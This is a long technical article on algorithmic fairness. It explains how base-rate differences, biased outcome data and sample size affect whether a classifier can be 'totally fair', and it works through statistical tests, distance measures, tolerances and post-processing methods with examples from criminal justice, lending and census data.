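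In this collection, 12 of the 16 comparisons by sex had a base rate gap under 5 points, while all five comparisons by race had a gap of more than 6. Combining attributes makes the check harder to pass. A group's base rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so the largest gap between subgroups is at least as large as the largest gap between groups. For income, the largest gap between races was about 20 points, and it grew to about 30 when Bell and colleagues divided each race by sex.

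A gap in percentage points can look small when the outcome is rare. The arraignment gap is only 5 points, but the Black rate is nearly twice the white rate. Base rates affect predictive values through the ratio of positives to negatives, which in Adult is about 0.44 for men and 0.12 for women, 3.6 times as high for men. If an algorithm met equalized odds on these data and half of its positive predictions for women were right, 78 percent of those for men would be right.

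Recent research still relies largely on the old benchmarks. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) tested its method on Adult, COMPAS, a German credit dataset and a US medical survey, and found unequal outcome rates across groups in all four. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) criticize this reliance on a few datasets, some with contrived tasks or severe coding mistakes. They assembled 44 datasets along with software that calculates base rates, so the check is easy to run on more datasets. However, nearly 60 percent of the 44 come from the United States.

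Figures from systems in use are much scarcer than those from benchmarks. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a national child-welfare model in Latin America, built on data about 3.9 million children. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. So someone deciding whether to demand total fairness will usually have to ask the operator for base rates.

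### When the measured gap is wrong

A group's recorded rearrest rate depends on how many of its members reoffend and how often the police arrest those who do. Suppose 20 percent of each group reoffend, but police arrest 60 percent of reoffenders in one group and 40 percent in the other. The recorded base rates are then 12 and 8 percent, so the check fails even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Unequal arrest rates can also hide a real difference. If 20 percent of one group and 16 percent of the other reoffend, arrest probabilities of 40 and 50 percent make both recorded rates 8 percent. An algorithm could then be totally fair in predicting rearrest without being totally fair in predicting reoffending.

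In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that rearrest data magnify racial disparities instead of reflecting actual risk. They point out that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. The evidence for this bias is strongest for offenses such as drug and traffic crimes, where police have more discretion about whom to stop.

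The pattern is different for violent crime. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. After adjusting for state, they found that Black and white offenders had similar chances of arrest for murder and rape. White offenders were generally more likely to be arrested for assault and robbery, largely because police made fewer arrests in places with a higher share of Black offenders. Arrest data for those two crimes would therefore tend to understate Black offending relative to white offending. But arrest rates varied so much by place and type of offense that Fogliato and colleagues question whether arrests are a reliable measure of violence.

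The arraignment study counted only violent arrests. For arrest bias alone to explain the gap it found, Black offenders would need to be roughly 1.8 times as likely as white offenders to be arrested for the same violence. Nothing in the data from the 16 states suggests a difference that large in that direction, though the study's jurisdiction may not resemble those states.

The child-welfare model has the same problem. Its outcome was entry into a protection program that separates a child from the family, so the base rate measures how often an agency intervened. The auditors tested five candidate outcomes and found that the developers had picked this one because the model could predict it best, not because it was closest to a violation of the child's rights.

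**Some outcomes are never observed.** A court learns who gets rearrested only among the people it releases, and an employer learns who performs well only among the people it hires. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people in each group would reoffend if released, and a judge detains 200 from each. In the first group, 150 of the 200 detained would have reoffended. In the second, the judge does no better than chance, and only 60 would have. The recorded rates among those released are then 150 out of 800, or 19 percent, and 240 out of 800, or 30 percent. The 11-point gap reflects how well the judge identified likely reoffenders in each group. Hiring can also distort base rates. If an employer holds women to a higher standard, the women it hires may outperform the men even when the applicants were equally good.

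**The length of follow-up changes the gap between the groups' base rates.** If members of two groups face a steady 1 and 2 percent risk of rearrest each month, about 3 and 6 percent will have been rearrested after three months, a gap of 3 points. The gap grows to 17 points after two years, but is down to 8 after twenty, because by then nearly everyone in both groups has been rearrested. Berk and colleagues chose 21 months because cases in their jurisdiction could take that long to resolve. That is a good reason, and the choice needs one because anyone free to choose the follow-up afterwards can make the gap look larger or smaller.

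**The data may count the wrong people.** Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found such an error in the COMPAS data. ProPublica meant to follow defendants for two years. It correctly dropped people screened too recently for a full follow-up if they had not reoffended, but it kept those who had. This wrongly left 998 recidivists in the file and raised the overall recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. PPV and NPV also changed substantially, while the error rates hardly changed.

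Both COMPAS rates in the table above exceed 36.2 percent, which suggests that they come from the uncorrected file. If the error inflated the ratio of recidivists to non-recidivists by the same factor in both groups, correcting it would lower the rates to about 31 and 43 percent. The gap would shrink only from 13 to 12 points, so the check would still fail.

Ordinary data preparation can also change which people are included and how they are grouped. The collection by Simson and colleagues includes three versions of the COMPAS data, with 4,743, 6,172 and 11,757 people, and their software lets users drop records with missing values or merge small groups. An auditor should calculate base rates for the population the algorithm will be used on, then repeat the calculation with other reasonable ways of preparing the data.

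### Is total fairness impossible in practice?

Berk and colleagues conclude that nobody can achieve total fairness in practice outside "highly artificial simulations". Their conclusion depends on both the mathematics and the empirical claim that base rates differ between groups. They call such differences "endemic" in criminal justice.

In criminal justice, the evidence that groups' base rates differ is convincing. Young men commit most violent crime, as Berk and colleagues point out, and no plausible correction for arrest bias would make men's and women's rates equal. The evidence on race is less secure because it depends more on the kind of offense and on police behavior. But bias in the outcome measure doesn't help achieve total fairness. If the recorded rates differ, the algorithm will not meet all the criteria on the recorded data. If the rates match only because of the bias, meeting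 the criteria is little evidence that the algorithm is fair.

*Accuracy and Fairness for Juvenile Justice Risk Assessments* warns against confusing bias in an algorithm's performance with bias in its data. The distinction is useful here because total fairness concerns only performance and takes the recorded outcomes as given.

The verdict is too strong as a claim about every field. The journal article contains an imperfect algorithm that achieves total fairness, with 300, 200, 200 and 200 women in the four cells and twice as many men in each. Berk and colleagues comment that such results "can occur in real data" but would be rare in criminal justice, which is hard to reconcile with an exception only for artificial simulations. They also extend their lessons to lending, hiring, college admissions and medicine. The extension holds for diabetes, where they cite base rates up to twice as high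 among some ethnic groups as among non-Hispanic whites, but it is much weaker for exam results by sex.

Bell and colleagues also challenge the pessimism, by allowing small differences between groups. They searched for lists of people to select that kept each group's FPR, false negative rate and PPV within 20 percent of a reference group's. In 29 of their 32 cases, they found a suitable list of at least one length. But their search used the actual outcomes, which no real algorithm knows in advance, so it doesn't show that anyone could train a model to produce such lists. It also didn't limit differences in selection rates or NPV, which total fairness requires to be equal across groups.

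Taken literally, the standard cannot be met even for the mathematics exam, because it allows no gap and the exam has one of 0.3 points. Whether that gap should count as failure depends on the tolerance, which someone has to set before looking at the results.

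## Measuring total fairness on data and setting a tolerance

Total fairness holds exactly when the four cell proportions are the same for both groups. An auditor who has predictions and outcomes can therefore test the two groups' tables against each other directly, instead of checking the five criteria one at a time, which would mean comparing seven numbers.

### One test in place of five

The standard tool is the chi-squared test of homogeneity. It starts from the hypothesis that both groups come from populations with the same cell proportions. In the parole example, 900 of the 2,500 parolees are true positives. Women make up 40 percent of the parolees, so under the hypothesis about 360 of the 900 would be women, but the actual number is 300. For each count, the auditor squares the difference between the actual and expected numbers and divides the result by the expected number.

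| | Women: actual (expected) | Men: actual (expected) | Contribution of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 300 (360) | 600 (540) | 16.7 |
| False negatives | 200 (240) | 400 (360) | 11.1 |
| False positives | 200 (160) | 200 (240) | 16.7 |
| True negatives | 300 (240) | 300 (360) | 25.0 |

The contributions add up to about 69.4. If the hypothesis were true, the total would follow a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, one for each free number in a group's table, and would exceed 7.81 only 5 percent of the time. A total of 69.4 would occur less than once in a hundred trillion samples, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

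Empty cells cause little trouble here. If an algorithm makes no errors in either group, the auditor drops the empty false positive and false negative cells. The remaining test has 1 degree of freedom and amounts to comparing base rates.

Testing the whole table also guards against an algorithm that passes one criterion but fails another. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) trained a neural network on the Adult income data with a constraint on selection rates. The selection rates for men and women ended up 0.4 percentage points apart, but the true positive rates were 32 percentage points apart.

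A low total doesn't prove that the groups match, though. If the parole data were 20 times smaller, with 50 women and 75 men in the same proportions, the total would fall to 3.5. A total at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time if the groups matched, so the test would not reject equality, even though the tables differ as much as before. Detecting a difference of this size four times out of five takes about 390 parolees. An operator who wants to pass the test therefore has a reason to supply as little data as possible.

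Large samples create the reverse problem. Suppose each group has 100,000 people and each cell proportion is a quarter of a percentage point away from 0.25, in opposite directions for the two groups. The total is then 20 and the test firmly rejects equality, even though the groups differ by only half a point in each cell, which hardly anyone would care about. To deal with either problem, an auditor needs to measure how different the two tables are, not only test whether they differ.

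### A single measure of distance

A simple measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' cell proportions:

D = ½ × (|TP_a − TP_b| + |FN_a − FN_b| + |FP_a − FP_b| + |TN_a − TN_b|)

For the parole tables, D is half of 0.100 + 0.067 + 0.067 + 0.100, or about 0.167. D, which statisticians call the total variation distance, is the share of one group that would have to change cells for its table to match the other's. Here, 250 of the 1,500 men would have to move from the top row (those who failed) to the bottom row. When Berk and colleagues retuned the algorithm to equalize the men's error ratio, D rose to 0.233, so by this measure the algorithm moved further from total fairness.

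D is also useful for audits because it is the largest gap you can find by comparing the share of each group that falls in any set of cells. With four cells, there are only seven gaps to consider: those in the four individual cells, the selection rate (TP + FP), accuracy (TP + TN) and the base rate (TP + FN). D equals the largest of the seven, so none of the others can exceed it.

The remaining rates are fractions of only part of a group, and their limits are looser. For TPR, a little algebra gives

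TPR_a − TPR_b = [(1 − TPR_b) × (TP_a − TP_b) − TPR_b × (FN_a − FN_b)] / p_a

The two weights in the bracket add up to 1, and neither cell difference can exceed D, so the bracket can't exceed D either. The gap in TPR is therefore at most D divided by p_a. Swapping the groups gives the same limit with p_b in place of p_a, so the auditor can use whichever base rate is larger. The same argument limits the gaps in the other rates.

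| Gap in | Cannot exceed | Limit for the parole tables | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | D | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy | D | 0.17 | 0 |
| Base rate | D | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| TPR | D / larger p | 0.25 | 0 |
| FPR | D / larger (1 − p) | 0.33 | 0 |
| PPV | D / larger q | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| NPV | D / larger (1 − q) | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The division matters most for rare outcomes. If D is 0.02 and the larger base rate is 10 percent, the true positive rates can still be 20 points apart. For D alone to guarantee a gap of no more than 5 points at that base rate, it must be at most 0.005.

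D can never be smaller than the gap in base rates, so a lower bound on D can be calculated from the outcome records before anyone trains a model. D equals that bound for any algorithm that meets equalized odds, such as the parole algorithm. In the arraignment data, the bound was about 0.05, while the rebuilt tables give a D of about 0.25.

Treatment equality is missing from the table because D does not limit how much the ratio of false negatives to false positives can differ between groups. Suppose one group has 1 percent false negatives and 2 percent false positives, another has the reverse, and everything else matches. D is only 0.01, but the ratios are 0.5 and 2.

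### Testing for near-equality

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor chooses a margin, say 5 points, and starts from the hypothesis that D is at least that large. The algorithm passes only if the data give strong evidence against that hypothesis.

Since D is the largest of seven gaps, the auditor can test it by calculating an ordinary 90 percent confidence interval for each gap. The algorithm passes only if all seven intervals lie between −5 and +5 points. An algorithm whose true D is 5 points or more then has at most about a 5 percent chance of passing. The auditor doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because the algorithm must pass all seven.

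This test gives sensible results in both earlier cases. For 50 women and 75 men, the interval for the gap in base rates runs from about 2 to 31 points, so the algorithm fails. For two groups of 100,000, the largest gap is 1 point, with an interval from 0.6 to 1.4, so it passes. Small samples no longer help the operator, because with a base rate near one half, each group needs about 540 people before the interval fits inside the margin, even if the observed gap is zero.

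Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, set up a test for the ratio of two groups' success rates. Their null hypothesis is that the ratio is at or below a chosen level, so the data have to show that it is higher. In the German credit data, the ratio by origin was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.87. The point estimate alone would count as a violation of a 0.8 standard, but the interval includes values above and below 0.8, so the data don't establish whether the standard is met.

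Exact equality is still a common starting point. *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (2020) tests for it but notes that regulators may prefer a version that allows a fixed difference.

The amount of data such a test needs depends mainly on how close the true gap is to the margin. Pitsiorlas and colleagues simulated an auditor who queries a system one person at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way. They set a tolerance of 5 points and a maximum of 4,000 queries, and ran each audit 20 times. The table covers audits in which the auditor saw only the yes-or-no predictions.

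| What the auditor compared by sex | True gap | Average queries | Result of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, Adult | 17.2 points | 191 | 20 violations |
| Selection rate, California census data | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 15 violations, 5 inconclusive |
| TPR, Adult | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 4 violations, 16 inconclusive |
| TPR, California census data | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 14 passes, 6 inconclusive |

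The TPR audits were harder partly because TPR counts only people with a positive outcome, which left 3,362 people in the Adult data. Total fairness requires groups to match on conditional rates like TPR as well as on all the other criteria. An auditor with a budget of a few thousand cases should expect inconclusive results to be common, and whoever commissions the audit should decide beforehand how to handle them.

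### How small a tolerance can be

Base rates also limit which tolerances make sense. Suppose someone accepts differences of up to ε in each of selection rate, PPV and NPV, the three numbers that determine the whole table. Subtracting one group's base-rate formula from the other's gives

p_a − p_b = q_a × (PPV_a − PPV_b) − (1 − q_a) × (NPV_a − NPV_b) + (q_a − q_b) × (PPV_b + NPV_b − 1)

The first two terms weight the two gaps by q_a and 1 − q_a, so together they come to at most ε. In the third term, the last factor lies between −1 and 1, so that term is at most ε as well. The base rates can therefore differ by no more than 2ε. (Matsui Smola and Smola prove a close relative of this limit for scores.)

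If base rates differ by 10 points, at least one of the three numbers must differ between the groups by 5 points or more. No algorithm can meet a contract that requires total fairness within 3 points for such groups. In Adult, the base rates for men and women differ by 19.5 points, so the minimum is almost 10 points.

Two groups can come very close to the limit:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
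| Selection rate | 45% | 40% |
| PPV | 100% | 95% |
| NPV | 95% | 100% |
| Base rate | 47.75% | 38% |

All three numbers differ by exactly 5 points, and the base rates differ by 9.75 points. But this requires an extremely accurate algorithm that makes only false negatives in group a and only false positives in group b. That algorithm is about as far from treatment equality as possible, and its TPRs differ by 5.8 points, which is outside the tolerance.

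Ordinary algorithms need a larger tolerance. As long as PPV and NPV add up to at least 1, the formula limits the gap in base rates to ε × (PPV + NPV). When both are 0.60, as for the women on parole, a 10-point gap requires a tolerance of at least 8.3 points. When predictions are uninformative, the same gap requires a tolerance of at least 10 points.

A tolerance can also be a ratio. The best-known example is the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which treats a selection rate below 80 percent of the most favored group's as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the rule as a general convention in fairness research. Two rates can meet a difference tolerance but fail a ratio tolerance, or the reverse. False positive rates of 0.2 percent and 4 percent are within 5 points of each other, but one is twenty times the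 other. Rates of 70 and 80 percent are 10 points apart, but their ratio is 0.875, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

People sometimes confuse differences with ratios. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference in selection rates. Selection rates of 10 and 25 percent would pass that test, since they differ by 0.15, but their ratio is 0.4, well below the 0.8 that the actual rule requires. People agreeing on a tolerance should specify whether it applies to a difference or a ratio, which quantities it covers, and which group is the reference.

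No choice of tolerance can correct for bad outcome data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a 2026 hiring study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled the data until the base rates were equal. The usual measures then indicated parity, but audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10 percent.

### Is near-equality attainable?

Bell and colleagues make the main case for optimism. They argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality and that the impossibility results are much less restrictive without it. Their argument is partly algebraic and partly experimental.

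The algebra starts with accuracy, FPR and the false negative rate (FNR, equal to 1 − TPR). They allow each to differ between groups by a small amount and work out which algorithms remain possible. With gaps measured as group b minus group a, the result is

FNR_a − FPR_a = −[accuracy gap + p_b × FNR gap + (1 − p_b) × FPR gap] / (p_b − p_a)

(The printed version has the opposite sign on the accuracy gap, but this doesn't affect the result because the tolerance is the same in both directions.) If no gap exceeds γ, the bracket can't exceed 2γ, so an algorithm's FNR and FPR must lie within 2γ / |p_b − p_a| of each other. For base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, a tolerance of 5 points lets FNR and FPR differ by up to 50 points, which allows 75 percent of all combinations of the two. If the base rates differ by only 10 points, the same tolerance allows every combination.

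Bell and colleagues give a formula for this share, 4γ/ε_p − 4γ²/ε_p², where γ is the tolerance and ε_p is the gap in base rates. The formula is valid only up to a tolerance of half that gap. Beyond that point the true share stays at 100 percent, but the formula's value falls, reaching zero when the tolerance equals the gap.

The result is also less surprising than it looks, because these three criteria never conflicted much. The parole algorithm meets all three, although it makes many errors and the base rates are 17 points apart. Bell and colleagues write that equalizing three such metrics exactly requires equal base rates or perfect prediction, which is wrong for these three.

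Replacing accuracy with PPV brings back a conflict between the criteria. Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for this case, so they divided every rate into steps of one percentage point and used a solver to count the combinations that satisfy the constraints. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many solutions as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. There were the most solutions when both base rates were near 50 percent, so base rates of 40 and 50 percent allowed more solutions than 10 and 20 percent.

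Selection rates are absent from both sets of criteria, and that omission does a lot of the work. Take an excellent algorithm with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 in both groups, and base rates of 40 and 50 percent:

| | Lower base rate | Higher base rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| FPR | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| PPV | 92.7% | 95.0% | 2.3 |
| NPV | 96.6% | 95.0% | 1.6 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% | 0 |
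| Selection rate | 41% | 50% | 9 |

It meets Bell and colleagues' three criteria, as well as equal NPV and equal accuracy, within 3 points. Its selection rates still differ by 9 points, and the 2ε limit rules out bringing every measure within 5 points. Near-equality on their criteria is therefore weak evidence that near-total fairness is achievable.

Bell and colleagues searched for fair lists of people in the 32 cases, which combined 16 outcomes from five datasets with group attributes. They set the 20 percent tolerance on FPR, FNR and PPV as a ratio, so that a twentyfold difference like the one described above would not pass. They also capped each list's PPV at 70 percent and required it to match the PPV that the solver could reach without the fairness constraints.

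In 15 of the 32 cases, suitable lists existed at every length. In 14 others they existed only for some lengths, often only short ones. The solver found none in three cases:

| Outcome and groups | Base rates |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian-language exam, by sex | 4.3% and 10.7% |
| German exam, urban and rural students | 8.6% and 27.0% |
| Loan default, by education | From 10.5% to 25.4% |

In each of these, the highest base rate is at least 2.4 times the lowest. Travel time by race had a larger gap than any of them, almost 21 points, but its base rates ranged from 49 to 69 percent. Lists of up to 55 percent of the sample worked there. The ratio between base rates therefore seems to be a better warning sign than the difference. Raising the permitted PPV to 85 percent made short lists possible for the German exam, which left two failures.

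Passing with short lists is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. The diabetes data, where women's base rate is twice men's, passed only for lists of 5 to 10 percent of patients. A list of 5 percent contains 26 of the 520 patients, and at most 18 of them can be among the 320 with the disease. The list leaves out at least 94 percent of the sick, so the FNR is close to 1 for nearly every group, and the ratio between groups is almost certain to be close to 1 as well. If the list included 3 percent of sick people in one group and 9 percent in another, the FNRs would be 97 and 91 percent, well within the limits, although one group's TPR would be three times the other's.

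**Attempts that include selection rates.** *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) relaxes statistical parity, equalized odds and equal predictive values together. The method sorts a model's scores into bins and moves some people to other bins, with different probabilities for each group. In a test that predicted poverty from census data, the violation of statistical parity fell from 0.021 to 0.011 and that of equalized odds from 0.033 to 0.014, while the violation of equal predictive values rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.155. The model's ability to rank people was almost unchanged.

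Those figures are smaller than the ones an auditor would report, because each is the largest gap in any single bin, and gaps in many bins can add up. In one experiment, Hsu and colleagues used 50 bins and a tolerance of 0.03 per bin. If the bins are of equal size, each holds 2 percent of people, which is less than the tolerance, so the tolerance places little limit on the difference in selection rates at a cutoff. With two bins, their criteria would become the usual ones, and the 2ε limit would apply.

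More recent work has mostly repeated the optimistic conclusion. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 datasets to argue that the theorems overstate practical tradeoffs, and that many models are approximately fair on several metrics once some disparity is allowed. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* treats the conflict between metrics as a reason to report several. But the two fairness metrics it reports for every domain are the gaps in statistical parity and equalized odds, which leaves out predictive values.

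### Small and intersecting groups

Two samples from identical populations almost never have identical tables. If both populations have the parole women's proportions and the auditor samples 50 people from each, D averages about 0.14, nearly as large as the 0.167 between the real parole groups. With 1,000 people from each, the average falls to about 0.03. A rule such as "D must be below 0.05", applied regardless of sample size, would therefore fail almost every small group.

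Ferrara and colleagues built a procedure to address this problem, starting with statistical parity. When there are at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the group, they use a standard large-sample test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test, which first treats all possible proportions as equally likely, then updates those probabilities with the observed counts and draws many values of the gap in selection rates from the updated distribution. If the central 95 percent of those values excludes zero, they report a violation.

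Their method also shows when a group is too small for an audit to detect a disadvantage. If half of all people get a negative decision, a group of 10 needs at least 9 negative decisions before the test finds a disadvantage. If 90 percent of people get one, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. In any smaller group, even rejecting everyone would not count as evidence. Ferrara and colleagues call this the "no-power" zone, and a finding of "no significant violation" there gives no reassurance.

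The large-sample approach provably extends to any smooth function of cell probabilities, including TPR, PPV and the seven gaps behind D. It doesn't extend to D itself when two tables match, because absolute values aren't smooth at zero. This is another reason to test the seven gaps separately.

Intersecting groups make total fairness harder to assess. Two sexes and four racial categories give eight groups with 32 cells. The homogeneity test still works, with 21 degrees of freedom and a 5 percent cutoff of 32.7, but it doesn't show which groups differ. Comparing every pair takes 28 tests, and at the 5 percent level one or two would fail by chance even if all eight populations were identical. Ferrara (2026) warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small intersecting groups and miss real disparities in large ones.

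Bell and colleagues repeated their search with race and sex combined, for the five outcomes from the American survey. They expected finer groups to leave fewer solutions, because the gaps in base rates can only grow. This happened for income, where suitable lists reached 50 percent of the sample by race but only 35 percent by race and sex. For public medical coverage and travel time, the range grew instead. They do not explain this, but a change of reference group could be responsible, since every ratio depends on it. They also set aside some results outside the limits as "pathological", because a group had only one or two false positives or false negatives. Audits of small groups will often run into such cases.

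### The instability of the error ratio

Small numbers affect treatment equality most, because it counts only the algorithm's mistakes. Suppose an algorithm makes five mistakes about a group of 50 people, two false negatives and three false positives. The ratio of false negatives to false positives is 0.67. If one of the false positives had been a false negative instead, the ratio would be 1.5, more than double, even though D between the two versions of the table is only 0.02.

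Suppose the true rates of false negatives and false positives are both 4 percent, so the true ratio is 1. The table shows roughly what an auditor would find in samples of different sizes.

| People in the group | Expected errors of each kind | 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.14 to 7.1 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.54 to 1.9 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 0.82 to 1.2 |

The first row is only a rough guide because about 13 percent of samples of 50 would contain no false positives, leaving the ratio undefined. Comparing two groups adds the uncertainty of both. If the two ratios are actually equal, an auditor needs more than 200 errors of each kind in each group to show with a 90 percent interval that they are within 25 percent of each other. At these error rates, that requires about 5,400 people per group.

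A more accurate algorithm is harder to certify because it makes fewer errors from which to estimate the ratio of false negatives to false positives. Cutting both error rates from 4 to 1 percent quadruples the number of people needed. For small groups, an auditor does better to report the proportions of false negatives and false positives with their intervals, and to report the ratio only for groups with hundreds of errors of each kind.

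## Building a classifier that meets total fairness

When two groups have the same base rate, a classifier that meets equalized odds meets the other criteria too. A designer then only has to match the true positive rate and false positive rate across the groups, and can do so by adjusting an existing algorithm's decisions without retraining it.

### Matching error rates with a coin toss

The standard method comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which plots each group as a point on a graph, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. Rejecting everybody puts a group at (0, 0), accepting everybody puts it at (1, 1), and reversing every prediction puts it at (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR). A designer who chooses at random between these three policies and the original predictions can reach any point in the quadrilateral whose corners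 are the four resulting points, and no point outside it.

Equalized odds is achievable at any point that lies in both groups' quadrilaterals. Finding the point that minimizes the expected loss from errors is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. It has four unknowns, two for each group: the chance of a final "yes" after a predicted "yes", and the chance after a predicted "no".

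Suppose 40 percent of each group are actual positives. The algorithm has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 for group A, and a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3 for group B. A's point lies outside B's quadrilateral, so no adjustment can raise B to A's level. But the designer can lower A to B's level by replacing the predictions for a random third of group A with fair coin tosses. A's TPR becomes ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.7, and its FPR becomes ⅔ × 0.2 + ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.3.

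| | A before | A after | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| False negatives | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| False positives | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| True negatives | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The resulting classifier is totally fair. Half of the coin tosses match the original prediction, so the procedure reverses one decision in six. For every 1,000 people in group A, about 133 correct decisions become wrong and 33 wrong ones become right. Nobody in group B gets a better decision, which is the main ethical objection to the method.

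The fair point with the lowest loss can be useless. Suppose a false positive counts twice as much as a false negative. At the shared point, the loss is 2 × 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.48 per person, while rejecting everybody gives a loss of only 0.40. The linear program would therefore reject everyone in both groups, although A's original predictions had a loss of only 0.32 and were worth using.

An algorithm that produces a score gives the designer more options. Each possible cutoff gives a different point, and these points form a curve for each group. Where the two curves cross, an ordinary cutoff for each group is enough. Elsewhere, the group with the better predictions needs two cutoffs. Everyone above the upper one gets a "yes", everyone below the lower one gets a "no", and those in between get a "yes" with a fixed probability. Hardt and colleagues point out that the group with the worst predictions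 limits how good the predictions can be for both groups, which gives the designer a reason to improve that group's predictions.

They also prove that adjusting decisions after training loses nothing if the score is the true probability of a positive outcome, given everything known about the person, including their group. The proof covers any criterion that depends only on outcomes, groups and predictions, including total fairness. With an imperfect score, the loss depends on how far the score's error rates are from those of the ideal score.

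The method requires each person's group as an input to the decision. It also requires accurate estimates of each group's error rates, which Hardt and colleagues assume are known. If the base rates differ slightly, the adjustment still reduces D, the distance between the two tables, to its minimum, which is the base-rate gap.

### Results in eight domains

Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, implements this method as ThresholdOptimizer. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, dated September 2026, tested it in eight evaluations drawn from seven data sources. The table shows the gap in TPR or FPR between the most and least favored groups, before and after applying ThresholdOptimizer with an equalized odds constraint.

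| Prediction and groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism (COMPAS), race | 0.701 → 0.654 | 0.686 → 0.731 | 1.000 → 0.659 |
| Income (US census), race | 0.728 → 0.314 | 0.732 → 0.836 | 0.767 → 0.417 |
| Bar exam, race, first version | 0.543 → 0.060 | Not tested | 0.528 → 0.007 |
| Bar exam, race, second version | 0.543 → 0.061 | 0.524 → 0.472 | 0.518 → 0.016 |
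| Consumer loans, income | 0.038 → 0.047 | Not tested | 0.053 → 0.049 |
| Farm loans, business type | 0.005 → 0.047 | Not tested | 0.073 → 0.177 |
| Use of health care, race | 0.034 → 0.030 | 0.053 → 0.071 | 0.056 → 0.039 |
| Mathematics grades, sex | 0.204 → 0.188 | 0.263 → 0.180 | 0.314 → 0.114 |

The gap narrowed in 15 of the 21 cases. But only four of the 14 that started above 0.1 ended below it, and all four used the same law school data.

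Tiny groups explain some of these failures. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single prediction could determine the whole gap. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the starting gap for gradient boosting from 1.000 to 0.296.

The evaluation also included ThresholdOptimizer with statistical parity as the target. The gap in selection rates narrowed in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 0.2, or in 13 of 14 when the tiny groups were excluded. Where the gap started below 0.05, it widened in 3 of 4 cases. A designer should therefore measure the gap first and avoid adjusting an algorithm that is already nearly fair.

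Choosing cutoffs on the model's training data also caused problems. The random forest for mathematics grades made no errors on its training data, so those data were no guide to its errors on new students. Choosing cutoffs on them widened the gap in selection rates from 0.235 to 0.363, while choosing cutoffs on separate data reduced it to 0.007.

Equal rates across groups can also hide a drastic change in how often everyone is flagged. On the consumer loan data, gradient boosting flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. ThresholdOptimizer cut this ratio to 0.97, but only by flagging about 40 percent of borrowers in every quarter, up from less than 4 percent. The actual default rate was 20 percent. Part of the increase arose because the tool maximized the average of TPR and the true negative rate, while the original models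 used a standard cutoff.

Repeated runs at first gave different results because ThresholdOptimizer makes new random draws each time unless the user fixes the random seed. An operator who wants to explain or reproduce individual decisions needs to record those draws.

The evaluation shows that a classifier built to meet equalized odds can miss it by a wide margin on new data. It does not test total fairness directly, because it never imposed statistical parity and equalized odds together.

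### Changing the data instead of the predictions

When base rates differ, adjusting the predictions cannot make the tables identical. Some designers therefore change the data by giving some records less weight, deleting or duplicating records, or changing recorded outcomes.

In the parole example from Berk and colleagues, 1,000 of the 1,500 men fail. Halving the weight of each of those men gives this result:

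| | Women | Men | Men, failures at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| False negatives | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| False positives | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| True negatives | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| PPV | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| NPV | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The first and last columns are identical, so the algorithm is totally fair on paper. But the same 1,000 men still fail. A parole board relying on the reweighted table would expect a 40 percent failure rate among the men predicted to succeed, but the actual rate will be 57 percent.

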